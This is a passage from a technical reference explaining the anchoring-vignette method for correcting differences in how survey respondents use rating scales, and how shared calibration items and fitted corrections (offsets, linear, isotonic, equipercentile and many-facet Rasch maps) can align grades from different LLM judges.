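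A tie or reversal does no harm if the self-rating is clearly above or below both vignettes. The worst case is a self-rating between two reversed vignettes, which gives a range of 1 to 5 and so no information.

To chart $C$ for a whole country, researchers have to decide how to count respondents whose $C$ is a range. If they drop them, the remaining respondents may not be typical. King and colleagues instead split each such respondent equally among the values in the range, a method King (2007) calls simple but wrong in the lecture slides *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses*. King and Wand's replacement uses characteristics such as age and education to estimate which values in the range are most likely.

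According to the 2004 paper, $C$ is free of DIF if the two assumptions hold, but DIF can still affect $C$ when the self-rating ties with a vignette. Suppose two people have the same level of influence, slightly above Jane's. One has a threshold between Jane's level and their own, so they rate themselves a grade higher than Jane. The other has no threshold there and gives both the same rating. Their values of $C$ differ by one only because their thresholds differ. In *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data*, Wand (2013) revisited what assumptions such comparisons require.

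### Two vignettes and a straight line

The recode shows which vignettes a person falls between but not how far apart they are. If we're willing to treat ratings as points on a continuous scale, the offset and slope from earlier in this reference give a finer answer. King and colleagues use a version of this model to explain the intuition behind their method. Leaving noise aside, respondent $i$ gives these ratings:

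$$y_i = a_i + b_i\mu_i \qquad\qquad z_{ij} = a_i + b_i\theta_j$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the respondent's own level and $\theta_j$ is the level of vignette $j$. Both equations have the same $a_i$ and $b_i$ because of response consistency. $\theta_j$ has no subscript $i$ because, under vignette equivalence, it is the same for everyone.

The scale for the true levels is arbitrary, just as the zero of a thermometer is, so we can set the lower vignette to 0 and the upper one to 1. Then $z_{i1} = a_i$ and $z_{i2} = a_i + b_i$, and solving for the respondent's level gives

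$$\mu_i = \frac{y_i - z_{i1}}{z_{i2} - z_{i1}}$$

The level is how far the self-rating lies above the lower vignette's rating, as a fraction of the distance between the two vignettes' ratings. Suppose two people both rate themselves 5 out of 10. The first rates the vignettes 4 and 8, so the formula gives (5 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.25. The second rates them 2 and 6, which gives 0.75. One vignette would be enough to correct the offset if everyone had the same slope. The second vignette makes it possible to estimate the slope too.

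The formula also shows how much a broken assumption biases the estimate. If people rate themselves $d$ points more harshly than they rate the vignettes, the estimated level is too low by $d/(z_{i2} - z_{i1})$. If a respondent perceives the upper vignette at 1.5 instead of 1, the estimate is a third too low. Neither error can be detected from the data, because a straight line fits any two vignette ratings perfectly.

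A third vignette makes some errors visible. In the table of invented respondents, let Moses be 0 and Alison 1. The first respondent then places Jane at (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, and the second places her at (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. The two figures would match if the ratings followed a straight line, had no noise, and both respondents perceived the vignettes alike. The mismatch doesn't show which of these conditions failed. Extra vignettes also can't reveal whether people hold themselves to a different standard, since that affects only the self-rating.

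### Modeling the thresholds

King and colleagues' full model treats answers as categories and allows for noise. It is an extension of ordered probit, a standard method for analyzing answers on a graded scale, and it has three parts. First, respondents perceive their own level and the levels of the vignettes with random error:

$$Y^*_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad Z^*_{ij} = \theta_j + u_{ij}$$

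Second, they turn each perception into an answer by comparing it with their thresholds. The self-rating is grade $k$ if $Y^*_i$ lies between $\tau_i^{k-1}$ and $\tau_i^k$, and the rating of vignette $j$ is grade $k$ if $Z^*_{ij}$ lies between the same two thresholds. Third, the thresholds depend on the respondent's characteristics $V_i$, such as country, age, sex and education:

$$\tau_i^1 = \gamma^1 V_i \qquad\qquad \tau_i^k = \tau_i^{k-1} + e^{\gamma^k V_i}$$

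The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order. The coefficients $\gamma$ describe how the thresholds differ between, say, countries. The respondent's own level $\mu_i$ also depends on characteristics, through a separate set of coefficients.

The assumptions play much the same role as before. Response consistency means that the same $\gamma$ applies to self-ratings and vignette ratings. Vignette equivalence means that $\theta_j$ is the same for everyone and that the errors $u_{ij}$ are not systematically higher for some respondents than for others.

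If people in one country rate themselves higher, they may have higher levels or lower thresholds, and it is hard to tell which from the self-ratings alone. The vignettes' levels don't vary between countries, so differences in how people rate the vignettes can be attributed to thresholds.

The recode works only for people who have rated both themselves and the vignettes. This model predicts thresholds from respondents' characteristics, so researchers can ask a random subset about the vignettes and apply the result to everyone. But two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same thresholds, even if one is much stricter than the other. This matters less for comparing countries than for comparing individuals.

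The researchers tested the model on 1,000 simulated data sets and recovered the true values with almost no bias. But they simulated the data from that same model, so the test couldn't show how it performs when its assumptions are wrong. *Testing Parametric Models Using Anchoring Vignettes against Nonparametric Alternatives* (van Soest and Voňková, 2012) introduces a way to check such models against rankings of self-ratings and vignettes, which require fewer assumptions.

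### China and Mexico

In June 2002, King and colleagues put the political-efficacy questions to 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 in three provinces of Mexico, as a trial run for larger World Health Organization surveys. Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for 71 years, in an election that observers widely regarded as free and fair. Nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Mexican respondents reported having less say in government than the Chinese respondents did.

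Both corrections reversed the order of China and Mexico. With the recode, 40% of the Chinese respondents fell into the lowest category, meaning they rated themselves below Moses, who can't vote and suffers in silence. In an ordinary probit analysis that adjusted for age, sex and education, China was 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico on the underlying scale. In the model with vignettes, it was 0.36 standard deviations below. The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.09, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

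The estimated thresholds explain the reversal. The Chinese respondents moved from "no say" to "little say" at a level of influence about 1.06 units lower than the Mexicans did, and their other thresholds were lower too. They had less influence than the Mexicans, but the gap in thresholds was larger than the gap in influence.

Nobody had a true measure of political efficacy to compare with these results. King and colleagues judged the corrected order to be right because it fits what is generally known about the two political systems. That is a reasonable argument for which country ranks higher, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gap or the 40% figure. The surveys also covered only a few provinces.

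The 40% figure depends heavily on response consistency. If many Chinese respondents held themselves to a stricter standard than they applied to Moses, they would have rated themselves below him even if they had at least as much influence. King and colleagues give a similar example of how response consistency can fail. The surveys included nothing that could rule this out.

### Checking against an eye chart

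Eyesight does have an independent measure. King and colleagues asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone they knew across a road. A random half rated eight vignettes about other people's vision, and a random half took a standard eye-chart test. The table gives averages, and higher numbers mean worse vision. The eye-chart figure is the distance in meters at which a person with normal vision would see as well as the respondent does at 6 meters.

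| | Eye chart | Self-ratings, ordinary probit | Self-ratings, vignette model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 8.0 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| China | 10.8 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The eye chart showed that the Chinese respondents had clearly worse vision than the Slovaks, which fits with the limited availability of glasses. Yet the two groups' self-ratings were almost identical before correction for scale use. The vignette model estimated that the Chinese respondents' vision was worse by 0.46 units (standard error 0.05), in the same direction as the eye chart result.

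This is stronger evidence than the comparison of China and Mexico because the eye chart doesn't depend on how anyone uses a rating scale. But it's a single comparison of two countries. The eye chart and the model also use different units, so the test confirms the direction of the correction but not its size.

### Choosing vignettes that carry information

The five political vignettes were close together relative to the noise in respondents' perceptions. In the fitted model, their levels came out in the intended order, from 1.28 for Alison down to 0.62 for Moses. But the noise in how one respondent perceives one vignette had a standard deviation of about 0.79, more than the distance from Alison to Moses. These figures imply that over a quarter of respondents would perceive Moses as having more say than Alison. Averaging over hundreds of people solves this problem when comparing countries,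 but the noise produces many ties and reversals in individual answers.

A good vignette separates respondents. King says a vignette about someone who ran two marathons last week is useless for measuring health, because nearly everyone will rate themselves lower. To compare two countries, King and colleagues prefer a vignette whose level lies between the countries' thresholds, so that people in the two countries rate it differently. In their experience, the first two or three well-placed vignettes provide much of the benefit, although they typically used five to seven. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a recent Swedish study, used four for a five-point scale, one for each boundary between answers.

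King and Wand turned this into a procedure. Researchers try out many vignettes in a small survey, compute $C$ for every possible subset, and keep the subset that carries the most information for its cost. They measure information with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{2J+1} p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of respondents in category $j$ of $C$. Entropy is zero if everyone is in the same category and highest when respondents are spread evenly. With five categories, the maximum is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. According to King's slides, entropy is the only measure that meets three requirements: it has its minimum and maximum at those two extremes, it increases with the number of vignettes, and it stays consistent when a new vignette splits one category into several.

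Ties and reversals complicate the calculation because they leave some respondents with a range instead of a single value. One solution is to assign these respondents whichever values within their ranges make entropy as low as possible. The result, called minimum entropy, is the least information that any way of resolving the ranges could give.

Wand and colleagues apply this to a survey of 3,500 people about political freedom, which had six vignettes. Kay often criticizes the government in newspapers and sees little risk in it. Michael speaks his mind, though he knows that people frown on it. Bob writes to newspapers but hides his name. Sonny lives in fear and says nothing about politics even at home. These are the results for some combinations of the four, along with the highest entropy possible for that number of vignettes:

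| Vignettes | Minimum entropy | Highest possible | Respondents with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, Sonny | 1.49 | 1.61 | 425 |
| Michael, Kay, Bob | 1.52 | 1.95 | 774 |
| Kay, Bob, Sonny | 1.85 | 1.95 | 532 |
| Michael, Kay, Bob, Sonny | 1.90 | 2.20 | 1,013 |

The Michael and Kay vignettes are too similar to be very useful together. The researchers had expected Kay to seem freer, but 32% of respondents rated Michael as freer, 24% rated Kay as freer, and 44% rated them the same. As a result, Michael, Kay and Bob provide hardly more information than Bob and Sonny alone. Adding Michael to the other three raises minimum entropy only slightly but nearly doubles the number of respondents with a range. Using all six vignettes would almost double that number again, and Wand and colleagues say that a researcher would need a specific reason to use them all. In King's data on sleep problems in China,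 one vignette could be better than three.

High entropy doesn't show that the assumptions hold. The vignette about the 20-kilometer runner might divide respondents evenly because they disagree about whether such a person is healthy. King and colleagues suggest checking which respondents put the vignettes in an unexpected order. Reversals scattered at random may be ordinary noise, but if they are concentrated in one country or age group, that group may be understanding the vignettes differently.

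## How would shared calibration items work for LLM judges?

To use anchoring vignettes with LLM judges, we treat the judge as the respondent. The judge's grade for a live item (a piece of work whose quality we want to know) replaces the self-rating, and calibration items, which every judge grades, replace the vignettes. Both of the method's assumptions still apply.

| Survey | LLM judges |
|---|---|
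| Respondent | Judge, including its prompt and settings |
| Self-rating | Grade for a live item |
| Anchoring vignette | Calibration item |
| Response consistency: people rate themselves and the people in the vignettes by the same standard | A judge grades live items and calibration items by the same standard |
| Vignette equivalence: everyone perceives the same level in a vignette, apart from random error | All judges perceive the same quality in a calibration item, apart from random error |

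The respondent is the judge, not the model or student whose work it grades. This matters because King and colleagues remark in a footnote that their method seems to suit every field with a DIF problem except educational testing, where the term comes from. They don't explain the exception, but presumably it's because students taking a test give no ratings to correct. A judge marking the test does give ratings, so the exception shouldn't apply to it.

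The prompt is part of the judge, so two laboratories that use the same model with different rubrics have two different judges. Each judge must grade the calibration items separately.

### How judges differ from survey respondents

Two survey respondents have only the vignettes in common, but two judges can grade the same live items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar contrast between human examinees and models that take tests. People can rarely answer every question, so test designers have to connect different tests through small sets of shared questions. Language models don't get tired or improve with practice, so all of them can answer every question.

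Judges can also grade the same item many times at little cost. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) prices a call to a strong judge at $0.00156, for about 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens, so a hundred grades for one item would cost about 16 cents.

Order effects are also easier to avoid. If each item goes to the judge in a separate call, as in Zhang and Yang's experiments, the other items can't affect its score. The prompt can also be identical for live and calibration items, whereas survey respondents always know when they are rating themselves.

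In another respect, response consistency is harder for a judge to satisfy than for a respondent. A respondent rates only themselves, but a judge may grade thousands of live items from many models, and it has to apply the same standard to all of them as to the calibration items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines measuring a judge's errors once and using the result to correct its verdicts on several models. This works only if the judge's errors are effectively the same for every model it grades. Even moderate differences can distort a model's estimated accuracy, and they distort comparisons between models more.

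Surveys also average over hundreds of people, so one respondent's odd reading of a vignette has little effect. A judge is a single respondent, and repeating a calibration item doesn't average out its odd reading of that item. On the ENEM essays, Sunkavalli put the standard deviation of such reactions at 59 points and that of the noise at 43. With those figures, estimating a judge's severity relative to the other judges from a single essay graded once would give a standard error of about 73 points. Grading that essay ten times would reduce the error only to about 60, while grading ten different essays once each would reduce it to about 23. So it is usually better to use calls for more calibration items than for more repetitions.

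Predicting a judge's thresholds from its recorded characteristics, as survey researchers can do with respondents, looks unpromising, so each judge has to grade the calibration items itself. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which have the same developer and consecutive version numbers, graded the same essays 56 and 189 points below the human scores, respectively.

### When is a calibration set necessary?

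Live items can serve as calibration items if every judge can grade all of them and the judges perceive the items' quality in the same way. *AGORA* estimates its judges' thresholds this way, without a separate calibration set.

The resulting scale is tied to that set of items, however. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* shows that we can stretch or shift all the quality levels, adjust the judges' parameters to match, and get the same predicted grades. We therefore have to fix the scale's zero and unit. *AGORA* does this by assuming that item quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a level of 1 means one standard deviation above the average item in the set. If next month's answers are half a standard deviation better on average and just as spread out, an answer as good as one at level 1 this month will get a level of 0.5. The two months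 need some items in common to keep the scale the same.

Often the judges can't all grade the same live items. A judge may no longer be available, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study. A new judge can still grade the Portuguese essays for comparison with Sonnet 4's grades. But there are no Sonnet 4 grades for the English essays, so nobody can check how severe it would have been on them. Old live items can serve as calibration items for a retired judge if both the items and its grades have been kept. If the items were confidential or have been lost, only a calibration set that the judge graded before its retirement will help.

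Results from different laboratories raise the same difficulty, because a laboratory may publish its scores but not the transcripts behind them. Copyright and license terms can also prevent release. Sunkavalli could release the Portuguese essays in full but not the English ones, because the original competition's rules protect them. Laboratories could keep their live items private and still publish their judges' grades for a shared calibration set, if the set's license lets everyone use it.

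A company that monitors a product has a similar problem, since users' requests change from day to day. If the average grade falls, either the product or the judge may have changed. Li's solution is to mix a fixed set of old items into the stream and have the current judge grade them again. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so if their grades move by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

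Political scientists have used similar links to compare the scores that interest groups give members of Congress in different years. King and colleagues describe how Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder adjusted these scores using members who were scored in more than one year. This method assumes that a member's expected score stays constant, which is questionable for a politician but not for a stored text.

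A judge can grade both legal memos and poems, but no single item belongs to both domains, so each domain needs its own calibration items. Someone then has to decide which memos and poems represent the same level of quality, and the judge's grades can't determine this.

### A worked example

Suppose one laboratory grades answer X with judge A, another grades answer Y with judge B, and neither can share its answer. Both judges also grade the same two calibration items, one of low quality and one of high quality.

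| | Low item | High item | Live answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 | 8 | X: 7 |
| Judge B | 2 | 7 | Y: 6 |

Judged by the raw grades, X is better. As in the survey method, we can set the quality of the low item to 0 and that of the high item to 1, and then work out how far each answer lies between them:

$$\mu_X = \frac{7 - 4}{8 - 4} = 0.75 \qquad\qquad \mu_Y = \frac{6 - 2}{7 - 2} = 0.80$$

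The correction reverses the order of the live answers. Each answer scored one point below the grade its judge gave the high item, but one point is a quarter of the gap between judge A's two calibration grades and a fifth of the gap between judge B's.

The simpler recode $C$, which keeps only an answer's position relative to the calibration items, can't separate X from Y. Both lie between the low and high items, so both fall into category 3 of 5. Even a third calibration item at level 0.78, right between the two answers, might not help. If the judges round to whole grades, A would give the new item a 7 and B would give it a 6, and each live answer would tie with it.

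The formula gives a finer result partly because it treats whole-number grades as exact. If judge A rounds to the nearest grade, its 7 could mean anything from 6.5 to 7.5, which puts X between 0.63 and 0.88. Judge B's 6 likewise puts Y between 0.70 and 0.90. These ranges mostly overlap, even before allowing for rounding in the calibration grades. An average of repeated grades carries more detail than a single whole number, as does an average of the possible grades weighted by their probabilities.

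Random error adds to the uncertainty. Ignoring rounding, suppose that the corrected levels above are the true ones and that every grade has an error with a standard deviation of half a point. If each judge grades each of its three items once, the corrected levels will put X and Y in the wrong order about 40% of the time. If each judge grades each item 100 times and we use the averages, this happens less than 1% of the time. Those 600 calls would cost less than a dollar at Li's price.

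### What happens when an assumption fails

Repetition doesn't help if one of the assumptions is wrong. Suppose that judge B grades live work one point more generously than calibration items of the same quality, so response consistency fails. By the standard it used for the calibration items, Y deserves a 5:

$$\frac{5 - 2}{7 - 2} = 0.60$$

X is then the better answer, as the raw grades indicated, and the correction has replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

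Now suppose instead that judge B uses one standard for everything but sees more quality in the high item than judge A does, perceiving it at 1.2 instead of 1. Vignette equivalence fails. Judge B has an offset of 2 and a slope of 5, so it gives the high item 2 + 5 × 1.2 = 8. It still gives Y a 6, and the formula returns

$$\frac{6 - 2}{8 - 2} = 0.67$$

although the true level of Y is 0.80. The corrected levels now favor X, and Y is really better.

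| | X | Y, estimated | Y, true | Better by the estimate | Really better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Y | Y |
| Judge B is a point more generous to live work | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Y | X |
| Judge B perceives the high item at 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 | X | Y |

We can't tell from the grades alone whether the two assumptions hold. When judge B is too generous to live work, it returns the same 2, 7 and 6 as when both assumptions hold. When it overrates the high item, it returns 2, 8 and 6, which a judge with a slope of 6 would also return if the answer's level really were 0.67.

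Judges allow a check that self-ratings don't. Suppose the first laboratory releases X, which judge A's grades put at 0.75, and judge B grades it many times. If both assumptions hold, judge B's average should be 5.75, which also converts to 0.75. If judge B is a point more generous to live work, its average will be 6.75, which converts to 0.95. If it overrates the high item, its average of 5.75 will convert to 0.63. A mismatch on one answer shows that an assumption has failed, but not which one or for which judge. The check would miss a judge that favors only the model that wrote Y, so the shared live items should include work from every model in the comparison.

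Zhang and Yang's experiments with new versions of judges suggest that a correction based on calibration items can fail on live work. Their judges graded 48 research proposals as calibration items and a separate pool of 220 proposals, which can stand in for live work. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.31 standard deviations on the calibration items and 0.33 on the pool, so subtracting the calibration shift would remove almost all of the shift on the pool. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 on the calibration items but only 0.11 on the pool, so the same correction would leave an error of 0.19 in the other direction, which is worse than no correction. The Gemma comparison is rough, since the pool figure is not clearly different from zero and each figure uses its own standard deviation. But it fits Zhang and Yang's warning that calibration items alone can overstate a shift.

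### Items with and without human scores

Calibration items can align judges with one another without anyone knowing the items' quality, as long as that quality is fixed and the same for every judge. In the worked example, we called the two items 0 and 1 without human grades, and we only had to know which was better. Zhang and Yang used reviewers' reports of defects to pick 12 sound proposals and 12 flawed ones for their calibration set, and added 24 that they hadn't selected this way.

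On such a scale, 0.80 means four-fifths of the way from the low item to the high one. This is enough to compare X with Y, but not to decide whether either is good enough to publish. For that, the calibration items need human scores. If human graders gave the low item $h_1$ and the high item $h_2$, an answer at level $\mu$ has a score on the human scale of

$$h_1 + \mu(h_2 - h_1)$$

With human scores of 3 and 8, X comes out at 6.75 and Y at 7.0. If the pass mark is 7, Y just passes and X fails.

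Human graders also use the scale in their own way. If they had scored both items one point higher, X and Y would each have gained a point and both would have passed. The order of X and Y wouldn't have changed, because the human scores enter the calculation in the same way for both judges. Errors in the human scores therefore affect pass/fail results more than they affect comparisons between judges.

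Calibration items without human scores can't reveal severity that all the judges share. For example, aligning Sunkavalli's twelve judges with one another would not have changed their average gap of 88 points from the human scores.

"The human standard" also depends on whom the researchers asked. Züfle and colleagues offer a calibration set of 32 recorded conversations between strangers, each scored for success on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores come from participants' survey answers about their own conversation, and outside experts might have judged the conversations differently. The scores run from 0.64 to almost 1, so any correction to a judge's grades for much worse conversations has to extrapolate.

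Some uses of calibration items need human scores less than they seem to. Li's monitoring method measures the distance between the judge's grades and human labels on the fixed items, and compares it with the starting distance. Because the labels never change, they cancel out on average, so the original judge's grades could serve as the baseline instead. The company does need human labels to find out whether the new judge is closer to people's standards than the old one.

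### The closest existing study

As of December 2026, no published study seems to apply the full anchoring vignette method to LLM judges under that name. The closest is probably *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), which doesn't cite King and colleagues. In it, Guerra, Qu and Hu tested whether judges grade an AI agent's answer differently when they can see what other participants told the agent. To put the grades on a meaningful scale, the researchers took 500 questions from each of three question-answering benchmarks and added one correct and one wrong answer to each question as calibration items.

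Their model assigns every correct answer a quality of +1.5 and every wrong answer −1.5, much as the worked example assigns 1 and 0. For answer $i$ and judge $j$, leaving out the effect of seeing the other participants' views, it calculates

$$m_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_j$ is the judge's severity and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A set of cutoffs, which all the judges share, turns $m_{ij}$ into probabilities for the grades 1 to 5. King and colleagues' model is more flexible because it lets each threshold vary separately. A judge that uses most of the scale normally but almost never gives a 5 would fit their model better than this one. Guerra and colleagues' model also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, although some are surely closer to the truth than others.

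A more serious difference is that the judges graded the calibration items with the correct answer in front of them, but graded the live answers without it. Guerra and colleagues had tested both conditions on the calibration items, with these average grades from four small open-weight judges:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer not shown | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
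| Correct answer shown | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

They used the grades in the bottom row to define the scale because the judges distinguished right from wrong much more clearly there. But the judges saw the correct answer when grading those items and wouldn't see it when grading live ones, so answers of the same quality would get different grades. A live answer exactly as good as the correct answers would get 3.91 on average, and the straight-line formula would place it at (3.91 − 1.60)/(4.90 − 1.60) = 0.70 instead of 1. A live answer as bad as the wrong ones would come out at 0.22 instead of 0. The corrected scale would shrink the difference between right and wrong answers to less than half its true size.

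Guerra and colleagues' own model isn't a straight line, so its errors would differ in size. Their main comparison is also less exposed to these errors because the same judge grades the same answer under two conditions. But for comparing live grades from different judges, it would have been better to have the judges grade the calibration items without the correct answer, even though this makes them look worse.

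## Which correction should be fitted, and how much error does it remove?

Once a judge has graded calibration items that also have human scores, we can fit a correction that converts its grades to the human scale. In the formulas below, $g$ is the judge's grade, $h$ is the human score, and $\hat h$ is the corrected grade, our estimate of the human score. If the items have no human scores, a second judge's grades can replace $h$, and the correction then converts the first judge's grades to the second judge's scale.

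### Offsets and straight lines

The simplest correction adds a constant to every grade:

$$\hat h = g + (\bar h - \bar g)$$

The bars stand for averages over the calibration items. If the judge averages 5 on them and the humans average 6, the correction adds one point to every live grade. This assumes that the judge is equally severe with weak and strong work. The correction requires estimating only one number, so 10 to 30 items can be enough.

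A linear map changes the slope as well. There are two common ways to choose it:

$$\hat h = \bar h + r\,\frac{s_h}{s_g}(g - \bar g) \qquad\qquad \hat h = \bar h + \frac{s_h}{s_g}(g - \bar g)$$

Here $s_h$ and $s_g$ are the standard deviations of the human scores and the judge's grades, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The first formula is the least-squares line, which minimizes the squared error on the calibration items. The second gives the corrected grades the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores.

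The factor $r$ makes a big difference. On the ENEM essays, Sunkavalli's figures imply a standard deviation of about 180 points for the human scores and 140 for a typical judge, with a correlation $r$ of about .515. If the judge grades an essay 100 points above its own average, the least-squares line narrows the judge's range and puts the essay about 66 points above the human average. Matching mean and spread widens the range and puts the essay about 129 points above the human average.

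The least-squares line pulls estimates toward the average to account for regression to the mean. When the correlation between judge and human scores is low, an essay that stands out in one judge's grades is likely to have a human score closer to the average. The line therefore works well for estimating one essay's score. It is less suitable for comparing two models' average scores, because it shrinks the gap between them by the same factor even though averaging has already removed much of the noise.

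Both maps assume that a straight line describes the difference in scale use, and both need enough items to estimate a slope. If a new rubric has only about five items, one option is to pull its offset and slope toward the averages for other rubrics. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) describes a model that does this, but its experiment covers only one rubric.

### Maps that can bend

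Isotonic regression drops the straight line and assumes only that a higher grade means an equal or higher human score on average. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_i \big(h_i - f(g_i)\big)^2$$

To compute the map, we average the human scores at each of the judge's grades. Wherever a grade has a lower average than the grade below it, we merge the two and give both their combined average. Suppose the items that a judge graded 5, 6, 7 and 8 have average human scores of 4, 6, 5 and 8, with equally many items at each grade. The map turns a 5 into a 4 and both a 6 and a 7 into 5.5, and it leaves an 8 unchanged. As *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes, the corrected grades on the calibration items have exactly the same average as the human scores.

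An isotonic map needs several items at every grade the judge uses. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted isotonic maps for three strict judges, using 300 expert scores for diagnoses by language models and 30 for diagnoses by ward doctors. The correction removed the average gap between judges and experts and made the judges agree better with one another, but it also narrowed the range of scores, because it raised them all and none could go above 5.

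Merging grades can also destroy information. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied isotonic maps to ten judges that checked whether text was grounded in its sources. On one dataset, the maps converted all the grades from five of the judges to a single value, which erased those judges' rankings. Their rankings had already agreed poorly with the human ranking.

An equipercentile map, also called quantile matching, lines up the two distributions instead:

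$$\hat h = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(g)\big)$$

$F_J(g)$ is the share of calibration items to which the judge gives $g$ or less, and $F_H^{-1}$ returns the human score with the same share at or below it. If 30% of the items get a 6 or less from the judge and 30% get a 4 or less from humans, a judge's 6 becomes a 4. The map can correct almost any difference in how the judge and the humans spread their scores. It requires enough items to estimate the share at every grade, so a longer scale requires more items. It doesn't use information about which judge and human scores belong to the same item, so using it assumes that the judge and the humans would rank the items in roughly the same order.

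### Why a judge's ranking stays the same

A correction leaves a judge's ranking unchanged if it always turns a higher grade into a higher corrected grade. The offset does this, as does any line with a positive slope or any curve that keeps rising. Isotonic and equipercentile maps can have flat stretches, so they may create ties, but they never reverse the order of two items.

Such a correction can still change comparisons between judges, since each judge gets its own map. A curved map, unlike a straight line, can also change which model has the higher average under a single judge. Suppose model A's two answers get 6 and 6, and model B's get 3 and 10. B has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. If the map turns 3 into 2, leaves 6 unchanged and turns 10 into 8, A has the higher average, 6 to 5.

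A correction can change the order of individual items only if it uses something besides the grade. LLM judges often favor longer responses regardless of quality, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* adds response length to the correction and reports that this made the rankings more accurate.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity on the scale of latent quality, where an offset works on the grades themselves. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for grades of summaries on several criteria:

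$$\ln\frac{P(g_{ijd}=k)}{P(g_{ijd}=k-1)} = \theta_i - (\lambda_j + \delta_d + \tau_k)$$

The left side is the log-odds that judge $j$ gives summary $i$ grade $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $d$. The odds rise with the summary's quality, $\theta_i$, and fall with the judge's severity, $\lambda_j$, the criterion's difficulty, $\delta_d$, and the difficulty of the step between the two grades, $\tau_k$.

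All these quantities are in logits, the units of log odds. Raising a judge's severity by one logit divides the odds of the higher of two neighboring grades by about 2.7. In Sunkavalli's version of the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 2.72 logits more severe than Llama 3.3 70B, so for the same essay and competency, the odds of the higher grade were about 15 times greater with Llama.

To calibrate a new judge, we first fit the model to grades from earlier judges or from humans, which gives a value of $\theta$ for each calibration item. The new judge then grades those items. We hold the items' $\theta$ values, the criteria and the steps fixed, so the only unknown is the new judge's severity. The standard estimate is the severity at which the model's expected total for the calibration items equals the total the judge gave. We can then use that severity to estimate $\theta$ for live items.

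This model estimates one number per judge, so it needs about as many items as an offset does. Its effect in points, unlike an offset's, shrinks near the ends of the scale. One logit of extra severity lowers a 50% chance of passing to 27%, but a 95% chance only to 87%. The model also handles missing grades, and judges can grade different live items as long as they all grade the same calibration items.

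The many-facet Rasch model makes strict assumptions. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that it treats all raters as equally consistent, and that models of this kind usually treat a rater's severity as constant across the work. The version above also gives every judge the same spacing between grades, so, like an offset, it can't correct compression. More general versions give each rater its own slope or thresholds, but estimating these takes more items, especially for grades the judge rarely uses.

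In the Rasch tradition, Sachdeva and Boudol treat poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the quality being measured, rather than as a reason to loosen the model. The Rasch model fitted the ENEM grades poorly because the five competency grades a judge gave an essay were more closely related than the model allows. Sunkavalli therefore used it only descriptively and checked it against simple averages, which put the judges in the same order of severity. Because every judge graded every essay, the averages would have been enough on their own.

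### How much error remained on the ENEM essays

Sunkavalli tested three corrections on the ENEM essays after the preregistered analysis was complete. Each of 200 random splits set aside 400 essays for testing and drew the calibration essays from the rest. The error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, averaged over the judges:

| Correction | Calibration essays | Error in points |
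|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear map | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile map | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays achieve most of what an offset can achieve. If the gaps between a judge's grades and the human scores have a standard deviation of $s$, an offset estimated from $n$ random essays has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$, and the typical error on a new essay is

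$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With $s = 159$, this gives errors of 167, 162 and 160 points for 10, 30 and 100 calibration essays, matching the table. Even an unlimited number of essays would leave an error of 159 points.

Correcting an average over many live essays takes more calibration essays than correcting individual grades, because the error in the offset doesn't average out. With these figures, the standard error of the offset is about 50 points with 10 calibration essays, 29 with 30 and 16 with 100. So 30 may be plenty for correcting individual grades but too few for comparing two averages 20 points apart.

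The linear map's advantage over the offset is too small to be sure of. Across the middle 95% of splits, the error ranged from 142 to 167 points for the linear map and from 148 to 173 for the offset.

Sunkavalli attributes the equipercentile map's poor result to overfitting, meaning that the map followed chance features of the 100 essays. But most of the difference would probably remain with more essays. In theory, the error of a least-squares line and the error after matching mean and spread are

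$$s_h\sqrt{1 - r^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_h\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

With $s_h = 180$ and $r = .515$, these come to 154 and 177 points, almost exactly the values Sunkavalli reports for the linear and equipercentile maps. An equipercentile map also reproduces the spread of the human scores, so it adds the same error when the correlation is low.

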